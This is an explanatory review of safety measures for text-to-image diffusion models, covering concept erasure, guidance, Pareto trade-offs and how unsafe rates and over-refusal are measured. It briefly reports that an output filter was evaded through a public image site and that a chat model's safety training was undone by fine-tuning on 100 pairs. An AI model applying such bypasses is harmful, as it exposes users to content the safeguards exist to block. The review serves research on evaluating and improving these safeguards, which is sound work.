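# Balancing image quality, semantic disruption, safety and diversity in safe image generation

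## How text-to-image models work and where safety measures act

A text-to-image model turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Developers train these models on huge collections of captioned images from the web, which include pornography, gore and abuse. Stable Diffusion, the model that safety researchers have studied most, was trained on more than two billion image-caption pairs. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023) report in *Safe Latent Diffusion* that Stable Diffusion's developers kept the images that the dataset's makers had marked as possibly inappropriate. The researchers also found that the model produces inappropriate pictures for some prompts that look harmless.

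Anyone who adds a safety measure to such a model has four aims. Harmful pictures should become rare (safety). Pictures should still look good and realistic (fidelity). Harmless prompts should produce what they did before, with little unwanted change (semantic disruption). Pictures should also still vary between prompts and between runs of the same prompt (diversity). These aims conflict because the model does not store its concepts separately.

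Safe-CLIP is an edited version of the component that converts prompts into numbers, retrained to keep violent imagery out. In *Safety Without Semantic Disruptions*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) tested it on a harmless prompt involving "red". The unedited model had drawn a boy, but the model with Safe-CLIP drew a dog. The new picture is safe because it contains no violence, and it can be as sharp and lifelike as the original, but the change of subject is a semantic disruption. Assessing diversity would require running the prompt many times to see whether the results had become more alike.

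Vice and colleagues attribute the first failure to the closeness of "red" to "blood". They call a harmless concept that is close to a removed one a "proximal concept". In their second example, "a chef slicing a piece of meat", the edited model replaced both the knife and the meat. They chose both examples by hand, in a paper that argues for a method without any editing, so the pictures illustrate the failure but don't show how common it is.

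### From prompt to picture

Much of the evidence on these trade-offs comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022. It follows the latent diffusion design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021).

The prompt first goes through a text encoder, which turns it into an embedding, a row of numbers for each word or piece of a word. Stable Diffusion 1 uses an encoder called CLIP. According to *oboro* (2025), training on 400 million image-text pairs led CLIP to place texts and images with similar meanings at nearby points in one shared space. CompVis, the research group that released Stable Diffusion 1, states in its model card *stable diffusion v1 1* that the encoder stayed fixed while the rest of the model was trained. Placing similar meanings close together helps the model handle prompts that weren't in its training data.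 It also explains the trouble with "red", because an edit that moves one point in the space tends to move nearby points too.

The model works on a latent image, a grid of numbers much smaller than the pixel image. A separate encoder compresses pixels into latents, and a decoder turns latents back into pixels. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the latent for a 512 by 512 pixel image is a 64 by 64 grid. Working on the smaller grid saves a great deal of computation and loses little visible detail. However, an ordinary image classifier normally can't check for unsafe content until the decoder has produced a picture.

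Generation starts from a latent filled with random noise, which is set by a number called the seed. The same model, prompt, settings and seed give the same picture, and a new seed gives a new one. Researchers can therefore isolate the effect of a safety measure by generating from one seed with the measure off, then on, and comparing the pictures.

A network then removes the noise step by step. In training, developers add a known amount of noise to the latent of a real image. The network receives the noisy latent, the step number and the prompt embedding, and predicts the noise. The training loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. At generation time, the network predicts the noise in the current latent and the program subtracts part of it, repeating this typically for tens of steps. The early steps determine the overall composition and the later ones fill in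 detail, so some safety methods act only after the first few steps.

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the denoising network is a U-Net, which shrinks the latent grid in stages and then enlarges it again. The prompt enters through cross-attention layers, which *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) locates at grid sizes of 64, 32, 16 and 8. Each position in the latent supplies a "query", and each token of the prompt supplies a "key" and a "value". The layer scores the query against every key, then adds a mixture of the values, weighted by those scores, to that position. As a result, the word "cat" has the most influence on the region where the cat is taking shape. The matrices that compute keys and values act only on text, so they are a convenient place to break the link between a word and its picture.

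### Guidance and negative prompts

The network's plain response to a prompt is usually too weak, so most systems amplify it. The standard technique is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training, developers blank out the caption for a random share of the images (CompVis used 10% for version 1.4), so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without. At each generation step it makes both predictions, and the program combines them:

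guided prediction = unconditional + s × (conditional − unconditional)

The number s is the guidance scale. Suppose that for one number in the latent, the network predicts 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it. At s = 1, the result is 0.3, the same as the conditional prediction. At s = 7.5, a common setting for this family of models, the result is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. The prompt's contribution has grown from 0.1 to 0.75, and the result is well above both predictions.

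Schramowski and colleagues give the usual range of the guidance scale s as above 0 and up to 20. Ho and Salimans showed that more guidance improves individual images but reduces variety, so fidelity and diversity already trade off before anyone adds a safety measure. Their notation can confuse comparisons between papers because their weight w equals s − 1, so w = 6.5 in their formula is the same setting as s = 7.5 here. *Normalized Attention Guidance* (2025) uses the same convention as Ho and Salimans, with a different letter.

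Guidance also offers a way to keep something out of a picture. Writing "no cars" in the prompt is unreliable: *Negation without Confusion* (2026) reports that pictures frequently keep a concept that the prompt itself excludes, even in models with stronger text conditioning. A negative prompt works differently. The user names the unwanted concept in a second text, and the program puts the prediction for that text where the unconditional prediction used to be:

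guided prediction = negative + s × (conditional − negative)

If the network predicts 0.4 for the unwanted concept, the number from the example changes from 0.95 to 0.4 + 7.5 × (0.3 − 0.4) = −0.35, and the latent moves away from the concept. But one scale now sets how strongly the latent moves both toward the prompt and away from the unwanted concept, so a user cannot strengthen the second effect alone. Safety methods that build on this idea therefore keep the unconditional prediction and add a third one for unsafe content, with a separate safety weight that sets how strongly the measure acts.

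The effect of a negative prompt also depends on when it is applied. Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, tracked the attention that negative prompts received in Stable Diffusion 2 over 30 steps, using ten prompt pairs for each type of word and ten seeds. Attention peaked around step 5 for nouns such as "glasses" and levelled off around step 10 for adjectives. They attribute this to the two predictions interacting only when one is subtracted from the other, so the negative prompt cannot locate its target until the main prompt has begun to produce it. When they applied "glasses" as a negative prompt in the first three steps only, glasses appeared in a picture that would otherwise have had none. The sample is small, but this case suggests that earlier intervention is not always safer.

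### Where a safety measure can act

Safety measures can act at every stage of this process. A measure causes no side effects in the parts of the system it leaves unchanged, but it doesn't make those parts safer either.

A prompt filter checks the text before generation starts and blocks or redirects prompts it flags as unsafe. Vice and colleagues, for example, built one detector that compares a prompt's embedding with clusters of known unsafe prompts, and another that uses a large language model to classify the prompt. A filter does not change the image model, so a prompt that passes produces the same image it would have produced without the filter, even if that image is harmful.

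Retraining the text encoder, as in Safe-CLIP, changes how prompts are encoded but leaves the denoising network and the decoder untouched, so the model's weights still hold the ability to generate harmful content.

Concept erasure changes the model's weights so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. Most versions change only the denoising network and leave the text encoder, decoder and sampling procedure as they were. Two methods recur in the literature. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) fine-tunes the network until its prediction for the unwanted concept matches one steered away from that concept. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) solves directly for new key and value matrices, without a training loop.

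Preference training also changes the weights, but it learns from pairs of pictures in which one is marked as better. It normally leaves the text encoder and decoder unchanged and uses no list of concepts to delete. Developers of open models have mostly used it to improve quality. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal et al., 2024), the Stable Diffusion 3 paper, applied it after the main training and reported better scores for following prompts. *Z-Image* (2025), which describes a later model, first used pairs that tested text rendering and object counting, and then a reward for realism, aesthetics and following instructions. Safety was not among those targets, though the same method could be used for it.

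A safety measure can also alter the model's prediction at each denoising step. Safe Latent Diffusion (Schramowski et al.) does this without changing the model's weights, so switching it off restores the original model. That is convenient for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but it is a weakness once users can download the model and switch the method off themselves.

The output filter acts last. It is a classifier that withholds finished pictures it marks as unsafe. It doesn't change the generation process, so a harmless picture that passes is identical to the original model's. If it wrongly flags a harmless picture, the user gets nothing rather than a distorted picture, an error called over-refusal. Stable Diffusion came with such a filter. Schramowski and colleagues took prompts they knew it would catch, tried them on the public image site lexica.art, and got the pictures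 apparently without restriction.

### What changed after Stable Diffusion 1.4

Later models differ from the 2022 design in ways that determine whether a given safety measure carries over to them. Some of these differences come from the training data. Esser and colleagues filtered out sexually explicit images before training Stable Diffusion 3, so a method tested on that model starts from a different baseline than one tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

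Newer models no longer rely on CLIP alone to encode text. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, a widely used open model from Black Forest Labs, combine CLIP with T5, a language model from Google. Qwen-Image takes its embeddings from a model trained on both language and images, as *DiTailed* (2026) notes, and Z-Image uses a small general-purpose language model, Qwen3-4B. A safety measure that edits CLIP therefore covers only part of the text input in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, and none of it in Qwen-Image and Z-Image.

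The diffusion transformer has replaced the U-Net. It treats patches of the latent image and tokens of the prompt as items in one sequence, so attention runs in both directions between text and image without separate cross-attention layers. The extent to which text and image share weights varies by model. In Stable Diffusion 3, they have separate weights and interact only in the attention step. According to *RT-Lynx* (2026), FLUX.1 has 19 of these dual-stream blocks followed by 38 single-stream blocks. Z-Image uses the same weights for both almost from the start.

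This sharing is a serious obstacle to concept erasure. In *Z-Erase*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) applied fine-tuning methods made for Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1 directly to Z-Image, and the output collapsed into noise. They attribute the collapse to the use of the same matrices to process the unwanted word and build the image, which means that suppressing the word damages the image. *Z-Erase* therefore confines the weight changes to the text tokens and freezes the path that the image tokens take.

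Many newer models also replace noise prediction with rectified flow. During training, the latent is a straight-line mixture, (1 − t) × image + t × noise, and the network predicts the velocity along that line, which is noise minus image. This changes little for safety work, because the guidance formula keeps its form, with velocities in place of noise predictions. Jiang and colleagues base their erasure loss on this substitution.

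Faster sampling makes it harder for safety measures that act during denoising to work. Z-Image needs about 100 network evaluations per picture with ordinary guidance. Its Turbo version needs 8, because its developers trained it to imitate the slower model's results, a process called distillation. Such few-step models usually run with guidance switched off, according to *VSF* (2025), which removes the usual way of applying a negative prompt. Turning guidance back on does not solve the problem. In one test with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, at four steps and a guidance scale of 2.8, the negative prompt "lake" failed to remove the lake, and the trees came out badly oversaturated.

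FLUX.1-dev is an intermediate case because it takes the guidance scale as an input but makes only one prediction per step, as *Fast and Useful* (2026) explains. In normal use, it therefore has no second prediction for a negative prompt to replace. Guidance scales are also not comparable across models, so 3.5 on FLUX.1-dev is not half the guidance of 7.5 on Stable Diffusion. *Fast and Useful* ran its guided baselines at 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 5 for its larger successor SDXL and 3.5 for FLUX.1-dev.

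## Why the four aims conflict

A safety measure has settings, such as how strongly it acts, at which generation steps and on which concepts. Changing these settings affects safety, fidelity, semantic disruption and diversity at once, and rarely improves all four. Multi-objective optimisation, the mathematics of choosing under several criteria, has exact terms for such trade-offs.

### Four objectives and the Pareto front

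Let x stand for one complete setting of a safety measure, including the option of leaving it off, and let X be the set of all settings on offer. Each aim becomes a loss, a number that is better when it is smaller:

f(x) = (unsafe rate, fidelity loss, semantic disruption, diversity loss)

The unsafe rate is the share of generated images that a chosen classifier or judge marks as unsafe. The task is to choose x from X so that all four losses are as small as possible. *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2018) gives the same definition for any number of objectives. Leaving out some of the four losses can let a useless program score best. For example, a program that answered every prompt with the same sharp photograph of a lake would have an unsafe rate of zero and no fidelity loss.

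One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on every loss and better on at least one. Suppose setting P has losses (0.10, 0.20, 0.05, 0.30) and setting Q has (0.10, 0.25, 0.05, 0.30). P dominates Q because it has a lower fidelity loss and the other three are equal, so nobody has a reason to choose Q. Setting R, with losses (0.05, 0.20, 0.15, 0.30), has half of P's unsafe rate but three times its semantic disruption. Neither P nor R dominates the other, so choosing between them requires judging which loss matters more.

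The Pareto front is the set of settings that no other available setting dominates. (Strictly, Emmerich and Deutz use the name for the loss vectors and call the settings themselves "efficient".) From any setting on the front, improving one loss makes another worse. If a single setting were best on all four losses, it would be the only one on the front and the aims would not conflict.

### Where the conflict comes from

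Harmful and harmless pictures draw on the same parts of the model. Bare skin appears in pornography, swimwear adverts and medical drawings, and a knife looks much the same in a stabbing as in a kitchen. Harmful and harmless concepts can also lie close together in the text encoder. A developer who edits only the exact point for "blood" leaves many other wordings that still lead to gore. A wider edit lowers the unsafe rate by blocking more of those wordings, but it increases semantic disruption because it also affects more harmless concepts nearby, such as "red".

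Many erasure methods add to the problem by shifting the removed concept towards what the model produces with no prompt, which carries little meaning. This works because guidance amplifies the difference between the model's predictions with and without a prompt. If the prediction for "blood" equals the prediction without a prompt, the difference is zero, and no guidance scale can amplify it.

But predictions for harmless neighbouring concepts also move closer to the unconditional prediction. In the earlier worked example, a harmless prompt contributed 0.75 at a guidance scale of 7.5. If an edit moves that prompt's prediction halfway to the unconditional one, the contribution falls to 0.375. Vice and colleagues measured this drift in three edited models. On average, the harmless neighbours moved about three quarters as far as the removed concepts in one model, and slightly farther than the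 removed concepts in the other two.

Some methods steer generation towards a harmless picture instead. Vice and colleagues assign one fixed phrase to each kind of harm, such as "full clothing" for sexual prompts and "a beautiful natural scene" for shocking ones. Their method starts two generations from the same noise, one for the user's prompt and one for the fixed phrase, and mixes the latents. Giving the phrase more weight makes the results for different prompts more alike.

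On Stable Diffusion 1.4, raising that weight from 0.75 to 0.85 and then 0.95 increased the images' contraction around their common centre from 55 to 248 and then 1,556, in arbitrary units. The prompts came from I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a set of 4,703 real user prompts likely to yield inappropriate images, so some of the lost variety was presumably the harmful content itself. The no-prompt region is also a single target. After an edit with UCE, one of the erasure methods, the images contracted in every category of harm.

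People also disagree about what counts as unsafe. One user may find a nude study obscene, while another regards it as coursework. If a safety measure clothes the figure, the first user sees a lower unsafe rate and the second sees semantic disruption. The same setting then has a different loss vector for each user and can be on the front for only one of them. Vice and colleagues let the model's provider define the unsafe categories and warn that filtering culturally relevant material may amount to discrimination.

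Even a fixed list of categories leaves room for disagreement. One language model classified 99% of the I2P prompts as inappropriate but assigned the dataset's own category to only 55% of them. Vice and colleagues attribute this partly to prompts that fit several categories. Better engineering can reduce the other sources of conflict, but it can't make one default setting suit users who want different things.

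### Trade-offs in models without a safety measure

The trade-off between fidelity and diversity under guidance is one of several that exist even without safety measures. Astolfi, Careil and colleagues (2024) mapped such trade-offs across several models in *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models*. Four of the models work from text alone: Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, SDXL, and SDXL Turbo, a distilled version of SDXL.

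For the first three, the researchers varied the guidance scale over six values from 1.01 to 12.5. For all four, they also generated a batch of images and kept only the top 10%, 20% or 50% by CLIP score, which is the similarity of an image and its prompt in CLIP's shared space. They plotted each combination as a point on two objectives at a time, and the points that no other point dominated formed the Pareto front.

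The three objectives were consistency (faithfulness to the prompt), realism (image fidelity) and diversity. The prompts were captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. To score consistency, one model turned each caption into questions and another answered them from the generated image.

The researchers measured fidelity and diversity both within each prompt and across prompts. For the per-prompt measures, they generated ten images for each of 5,000 captions. They measured diversity by how little the ten images resembled one another, and fidelity by how closely each resembled the nearest real photograph for that prompt. For the measures across prompts, they generated one image for each of 30,000 captions. They measured fidelity by precision, the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and diversity by recall, the share of real images that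 fall within the range of generated ones.

Prompt faithfulness and fidelity mostly rose together, and diversity fell as they rose. SDXL reached the highest prompt faithfulness, with at least 95% of the answers correct, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 were at the diverse end of the Pareto front. Within each model, the guidance scale had the largest effect. Raising it from 1.01 to 3 improved prompt faithfulness the most, and above 7.5 fidelity usually stopped improving. Filtering by CLIP score had a weaker effect in the same direction.

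SDXL Turbo had an especially poor trade-off between precision and recall. Its precision was the highest of the four models, but only slightly higher than Stable Diffusion 2.1's, and its recall was far lower. Astolfi and colleagues attribute the drop in recall to the adversarial loss that its developers used for distillation.

Which models looked obsolete depended on the objectives being compared. SDXL and SDXL Turbo dominated the front when the objectives were prompt faithfulness and fidelity, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 was back on it when diversity was one of the two axes. Similarly, a safety setting that keeps outputs varied may look dominated only because the comparison omits diversity. The choice of measure also mattered. SDXL was far from the fidelity-diversity front when the researchers used precision and recall, but on it when they used the per-prompt measures. They suspect that precision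 and recall penalise SDXL's smooth images, which lack fine detail.

A second test used prompts that named an everyday object and one of six world regions. Stable Diffusion 1.5 again appeared on the fronts more consistently than its successors. Differences between regions, which an average over all prompts would hide, grew towards the high-fidelity end, and the researchers suggest that maximising realism may reinforce stereotypes.

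Newer models have complicated the historical trend. In *DIMCIM*, Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025) separated what a model draws by default from what it can draw on request. To measure the default, they generated pictures from plain prompts such as "A table in a living room" and measured how evenly attributes such as wood and metal appeared. To test what the model could draw on request, they named each attribute in the prompt. Three of these researchers had also worked on the 2024 study, so this is not a fully independent check.

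Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev varied less by default than Stable Diffusion 2.1 and a smaller in-house model. Across the widely used models, as size grew from 1.5 to 8.1 billion parameters, results on explicit requests improved and default variety fell. A model that varies less by default may therefore still produce the variety when a user asks for it. Astolfi and colleagues could also inspect the in-house model's training images, and they found a correlation of 0.85 between variety in those images and variety in the output. Part of the loss in newer models may therefore come from the choice of training data, which they could not control for.

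Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, found progress instead. They criticise the 2024 study for using prompts that neither require variation nor control for it. In their own pilot, people who compared the diversity of two sets of four images were right 30% of the time when they weren't told which attribute to judge, and 82.5% of the time when they were.

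Raters then compared five models attribute by attribute. Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 did at least as well as every other model, while the older Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2 did not beat any other model. The researchers worked at Google DeepMind, and three of the five models are Google's.

This result does not overturn the earlier ones, since the 2024 study tested none of these five models. The criticism about unnamed attributes also doesn't apply to *DIMCIM*, which names them. The evidence supports a loss of default variety in the Stable Diffusion line and FLUX.1-dev, but not a rule that newer models are less diverse. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) compared generated images with real photographs for the same MS-COCO captions, and the photographs varied more than the output of every generator tested. SDXL came closest to the photographs, and PixArt-Σ,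 a later model, was furthest away.

### A weighted sum or a limit

Someone who has to pick one setting from the front can reduce the four objectives to one. A standard way is to take a weighted sum of the losses and choose the setting with the lowest total. The SaDi (Safety Disruption) index of Vice and colleagues, for example, gives the unsafe rate and semantic disruption a weight of 0.5 each and gives no weight to fidelity or diversity. It subtracts the total from 1, so a higher score is better. The alternative is to limit all but one of the losses and minimise the remaining one, which Emmerich and Deutz call the ε-constraint method.

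If every weight is positive, no setting can dominate one that minimizes the weighted sum of the losses. A dominating setting would be no worse on any loss and better on at least one, so its weighted sum would be lower. But a setting can be on the Pareto front without minimizing the weighted sum for any choice of weights.

Three settings show this. In the table, "damage" means everything the safety measure makes worse, w is the weight on "unsafe", and 1 − w is the weight on "damage".

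| Setting | Unsafe | Damage | Total at w = 0.3 | Total at w = 0.5 | Total at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

None of the three settings dominates another. A's total is 1 − w, C's is w, and B's is always 0.6, where lower is better. The smaller of w and 1 − w is never above 0.5, so either A or C always beats B. As w rises, the choice jumps at 0.5 from C, the least safe setting, to A, the most damaging one, and finer steps in w never select B.

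Under the rule "least damage with unsafe at most 0.7", C fails the limit. A and B pass, and the rule selects B because it has less damage. Any limit of at least 0.6 and below 1 gives the same result.

Plotting the settings with unsafe on one axis and damage on the other shows why. The straight line from A to C passes through (0.5, 0.5), and B lies on the far side of it from the origin. Minimising a weighted sum amounts to sliding a straight line outwards from the origin until it touches a setting, and that line always reaches A or C before B. If B were at (0.4, 0.4), it would lie on the near side of the line from A to C, and any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

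Das and Dennis (1997) give the geometrical argument for the general case in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*. Weighted sums reach all parts of the front only when it is convex, meaning that it bulges towards the origin. Emmerich and Deutz add that weighted sums tend to return only the extremes of a front that curves the other way.

Limits have weaknesses too. In the example, a limit of 0.5 makes the rule select A, which has the maximum damage, and nobody can foresee this without knowing roughly where the front lies. The rule can also produce ties. A fourth setting at (0.7, 0.6) would pass the limit of 0.7 and tie with B on damage, although B dominates it. Comparing tied settings on the remaining losses solves this.

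For safety, a limit is often easier to justify than a weight, because a provider can state the highest unsafe rate it will accept and others can check whether it is met. A weight's meaning depends on the units of the losses. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance), a common fidelity measure, often runs into the tens, while an unsafe rate lies between 0 and 1, so if the raw numbers were added with equal weights, FID would make up almost all of the total.

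Another rule, Chebyshev scalarisation, minimises the largest weighted distance between any loss and its best value. With all weights set to 1, A and C both score 1 and B scores 0.6, so the rule selects B. Emmerich and Deutz show that this rule can reach every point on the front, given a suitable reference point and weights. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (Frommann, 2026) tests weighted sums against three alternatives on one convex and one concave front.

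The weight w only ranks results after the pictures are generated, whereas a safety weight used during generation is part of the setting x and changes the pictures. In training, one weight can serve both purposes. If a developer combines a safety loss and a preservation loss into one number, the weight between them also shapes the model, and compromises like B may be out of reach.

### When two aims can improve together

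A setting that is not on the Pareto front can be improved on at least one loss without worsening any other. For example, when erasure methods made for older models turned Z-Image's output into noise, the solution was to place the edit better rather than weaken it.

A new method can also move the front by making new settings available. In the example, a method that reached (0.5, 0.5) would dominate B, with fewer unsafe pictures and less damage. Recent work on diversity has produced such shifts, though none of them involves a safety measure. *Diverse Sampling in Diffusion Models with Divergence-Free Particle Guidance* (2026) tested EDDY, a new sampling method, on SDXL, FLUX.1-dev and the newer FLUX.2-klein, with four images for each of 2,048 captions. At matched levels of diversity, EDDY scored higher than two earlier methods on all four quality measures, although each method still traded quality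 against diversity.

*Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) reports more diversity on Qwen-Image and Sana-1.5, with only a marginal change in how well the images match their prompts. Training can also increase diversity. In *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), fine-tuning FLUX.1-dev made the people in its pictures more varied in race and gender, while image quality stayed about the same. The gains were smaller than on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which was trained with eight times as many images per step.

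Astolfi and colleagues leave open whether the trade-offs they found are fundamental or whether better models will overcome them. A Pareto front drawn from experiments can't settle this, because it includes only settings that someone has tested.

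## Measuring safety and over-refusal

To test an image model's safety, researchers typically choose prompts likely to produce harmful pictures, generate several pictures for each, run a classifier over the results and report the unsafe rate, usually by category of harm. A system that refused every request would pass this test perfectly, so researchers also need a second test, on harmless prompts that look risky, to measure over-refusal.

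### Choosing the harmful prompts

I2P covers seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Schramowski and colleagues wrote 26 keywords and phrases for these categories, searched lexica.art for each one, and collected the prompts behind up to 250 images per search. The site matches searches to images rather than to the wording of prompts, so a prompt could enter the set because its image was violent, even if the text contained no violent word.

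An automatic text scorer rated only 1.5% of the I2P prompts as toxic, so a filter that blocks offensive words would let almost all of them through. One prompt in the hate category, for example, describes a developer losing his mind over failing code. A prompt's toxicity was also only weakly related to how often it produced inappropriate images.

The requests in ViSU (Visual Safe-Unsafe) are much more explicit. In *Safe-CLIP*, Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023) used a language model to rewrite each MS-COCO caption as a harmful version of the same scene. They first fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat on 100 hand-checked pairs of safe and unsafe sentences, which was enough to undo its safety training. They then trained it to favour rewrites that GPT-3.5 judged unsafe and that stayed close in meaning to the caption. The dataset has 165,000 entries, each with a caption, its picture, the harmful rewrite and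 a generated harmful picture.

The same methods can rank differently on the two sets. The table gives unsafe rates from Vice and colleagues for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Receler is an erasure method that attaches small trained modules to the cross-attention layers.

| Safety measure | Unsafe on I2P (%) | Unsafe on ViSU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9 | 26.2 |
| Vice and colleagues' method, safe weight 0.95 | 12.8 | 13.3 |
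| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 17.7 | 10.8 |
| Receler | 27.0 | 14.0 |
| UCE | 31.3 | 21.3 |
| Safe-CLIP | 32.6 | 11.1 |

Safe-CLIP ranks second of the five methods on ViSU but last on I2P. Vice and colleagues suggest that it benefits on ViSU because its developers trained it on ViSU rewrites that follow the same pattern as the test rewrites. They also point out that crude censorship works well on explicit prompts, since a model without the concepts of sex or murder cannot draw either. I2P prompts are more artistic, and their harm is less obvious. The results can't distinguish between these explanations, but they are a good reason to distrust a safety result from a single prompt set, particularly one that resembles the method's training data.

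### Classifying the pictures

Schramowski and colleagues generated ten pictures for each I2P prompt, or about 47,000 for every setting they tested. That was too many to check by hand, so they used two automatic classifiers. Q16, which is built on CLIP, detects a wide range of inappropriate content and had already been used to annotate LAION-5B, the source of Stable Diffusion's training images. NudeNet detects nudity. A picture counts as unsafe if either classifier flags it, and Vice and colleagues follow the same rule. The rule catches harm that one classifier alone would miss, but it also combines the false alarms of both.

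Those false alarms keep the measured unsafe rate above zero even when every picture is safe. At the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, the classifiers still flagged 9% of the pictures. Schramowski and colleagues believe that most of these were harmless, and estimate the false-positive rate at about 9% too. This estimate favours their own method, because it implies that the strongest setting produced almost no unsafe pictures.

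The effect on a measured rate is easy to calculate. Let r be the true share of unsafe pictures, h the share of unsafe pictures that the classifiers catch, and f the share of harmless pictures that they flag by mistake. Then:

measured rate = h × r + f × (1 − r)

Suppose that the classifiers catch every unsafe picture (h = 1) and that f is 0.09. A model that never produces an unsafe picture would still have a measured rate of 9%. Unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a measured rate of 39%, which corresponds to a true rate of 33%, so the error hardly matters, but it matters much more at low rates. Vice and colleagues claim the best result on I2P with 12.8%, against 13.5% for the strong setting of Safe Latent Diffusion. Under the same assumptions, the true rates are 4.2% and 4.9%. If the classifiers wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless pictures from Safe Latent Diffusion rather than 9%, its true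 rate would be 3.9% and the order would reverse. A one-point shift is plausible because each method changes the look of its pictures, which may affect Q16's classifications. Sampling error makes the ranking even less certain.

The floor also varies by category. At the strongest setting, the flagged share ranged from 6% for sexual content and illegal activity to 14% for violence. So a method with flagged shares of 12% for violence and 8% for sexual content hasn't necessarily done worse on violence.

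An average can also hide bad prompts. Schramowski and colleagues estimated that if a user tries 25 I2P prompts with no safety measure, about 96% of the pictures for the worst prompt would be flagged. At the strongest safety setting, 60% still would be. If the 9% of pictures still flagged on average were false alarms scattered at random, the worst of 25 prompts would have only about 30% of its ten pictures flagged. The flags must therefore cluster on certain prompts. Either the classifiers flag some harmless subjects every time, or the safety measure fails badly on a few prompts. Only a person looking at the pictures can tell which.

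### How definitions change the unsafe rate

Two papers can report very different rates for the same model on the same prompts. These are the published figures for unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 on I2P.

| Category | Schramowski and colleagues (%) | Vice and colleagues (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 40 | 38.6 | −1.4 |
| Harassment | 34 | 38.8 | +4.8 |
| Violence | 43 | 44.9 | +1.9 |
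| Self-harm | 40 | 48.6 | +8.6 |
| Sexual | 35 | 64.8 | +29.8 |
| Shocking | 52 | 61.2 | +9.2 |
| Illegal activity | 34 | 38.3 | +4.3 |
| Overall | 39 | 48.9 | +9.9 |

The gap is by far the largest in the sexual category. Schramowski and colleagues counted a NudeNet detection only if it was of exposed genitalia, and deliberately did not count other provocative images. Vice and colleagues state that they combined the outputs of NudeNet and Q16, but not which NudeNet labels they counted. The most likely explanation for the gap is that they used a broader definition of nudity. A different version of NudeNet or a different number of images per prompt could also have contributed.

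Mismatched definitions can even occur within one table. For unprotected Stable Diffusion 2.1, the main comparison by Vice and colleagues gives an unsafe rate of 26.5% on sexual prompts. Their smaller test, with 100 prompts per category, gives 57% for the same category. They took some figures in the main comparison from other papers, and the 26.5% may be one of them. Compared with that figure, their method seems to make the model less safe, with 35.9% unsafe at a safe weight of 0.75. In the smaller test, the same weight lowered the rate from 57% to 38%. Measuring the effect of a safety method requires running the unprotected model through the same classifiers, with the same labels, rather than copying its rate from an earlier paper.

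### Vision-language models as judges

A newer approach gives the image and written definitions of each harm to a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. This lets researchers cover harms that Q16 and NudeNet were not designed to detect. *T2ISafety* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used 1,787 prompts for toxic content and 646 for privacy, a category that I2P lacks and that includes public figures, identity documents and intellectual property. Another 236 prompts test fairness, measured by how evenly a model depicts people of different genders, ages and races.

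Their judge, ImageGuard, is an open vision-language model that they fine-tuned on human-labelled pictures. Two annotators labelled each picture as safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, named the category. When they disagreed, a third annotator also labelled it and the majority decided.

Li and colleagues report agreement with these labels as an F1 score. It combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe pictures caught):

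F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

ImageGuard scored 0.779 on toxic content and 0.875 on privacy. If precision and recall were equal, a score of 0.779 would mean that about 22% of its flags were wrong and that it missed about 22% of the unsafe images. On the same images, GPT-4o scored 0.470 on toxic content and 0.356 on privacy, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.429 and 0.552. The test was strict because the models also had to name the right category. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are general-purpose models from 2024.

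ImageGuard's lead comes mostly from its training data. Fine-tuning on the labelled pictures raised its overall score from 0.551 to 0.840, while the changes to its architecture and training loss added only 0.02. Annotators labelled the training and test pictures under the same definitions, which GPT-4o received only in its instructions. On three outside collections, ImageGuard scored between 0.683 and 0.704, and GPT-4o between 0.521 and 0.625. Other specialised judges' scores dropped much more on outside data. MultiHeaded, for example, fell from 0.942 on its own data to 0.175 on a collection of real photographs. A judge's published agreement with people is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on a new set of pictures without a hand-labelled sample of them to check against.

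ImageGuard rated 43% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's images for the toxic prompts as unsafe, compared with 17% for SDXL, 49% for SDXL Turbo and 40% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium also had the worst privacy result of the 15 models, with 66% of its images rated unsafe. Newer models in this group were not reliably safer, and a model's ranking depended on which harms the test included.

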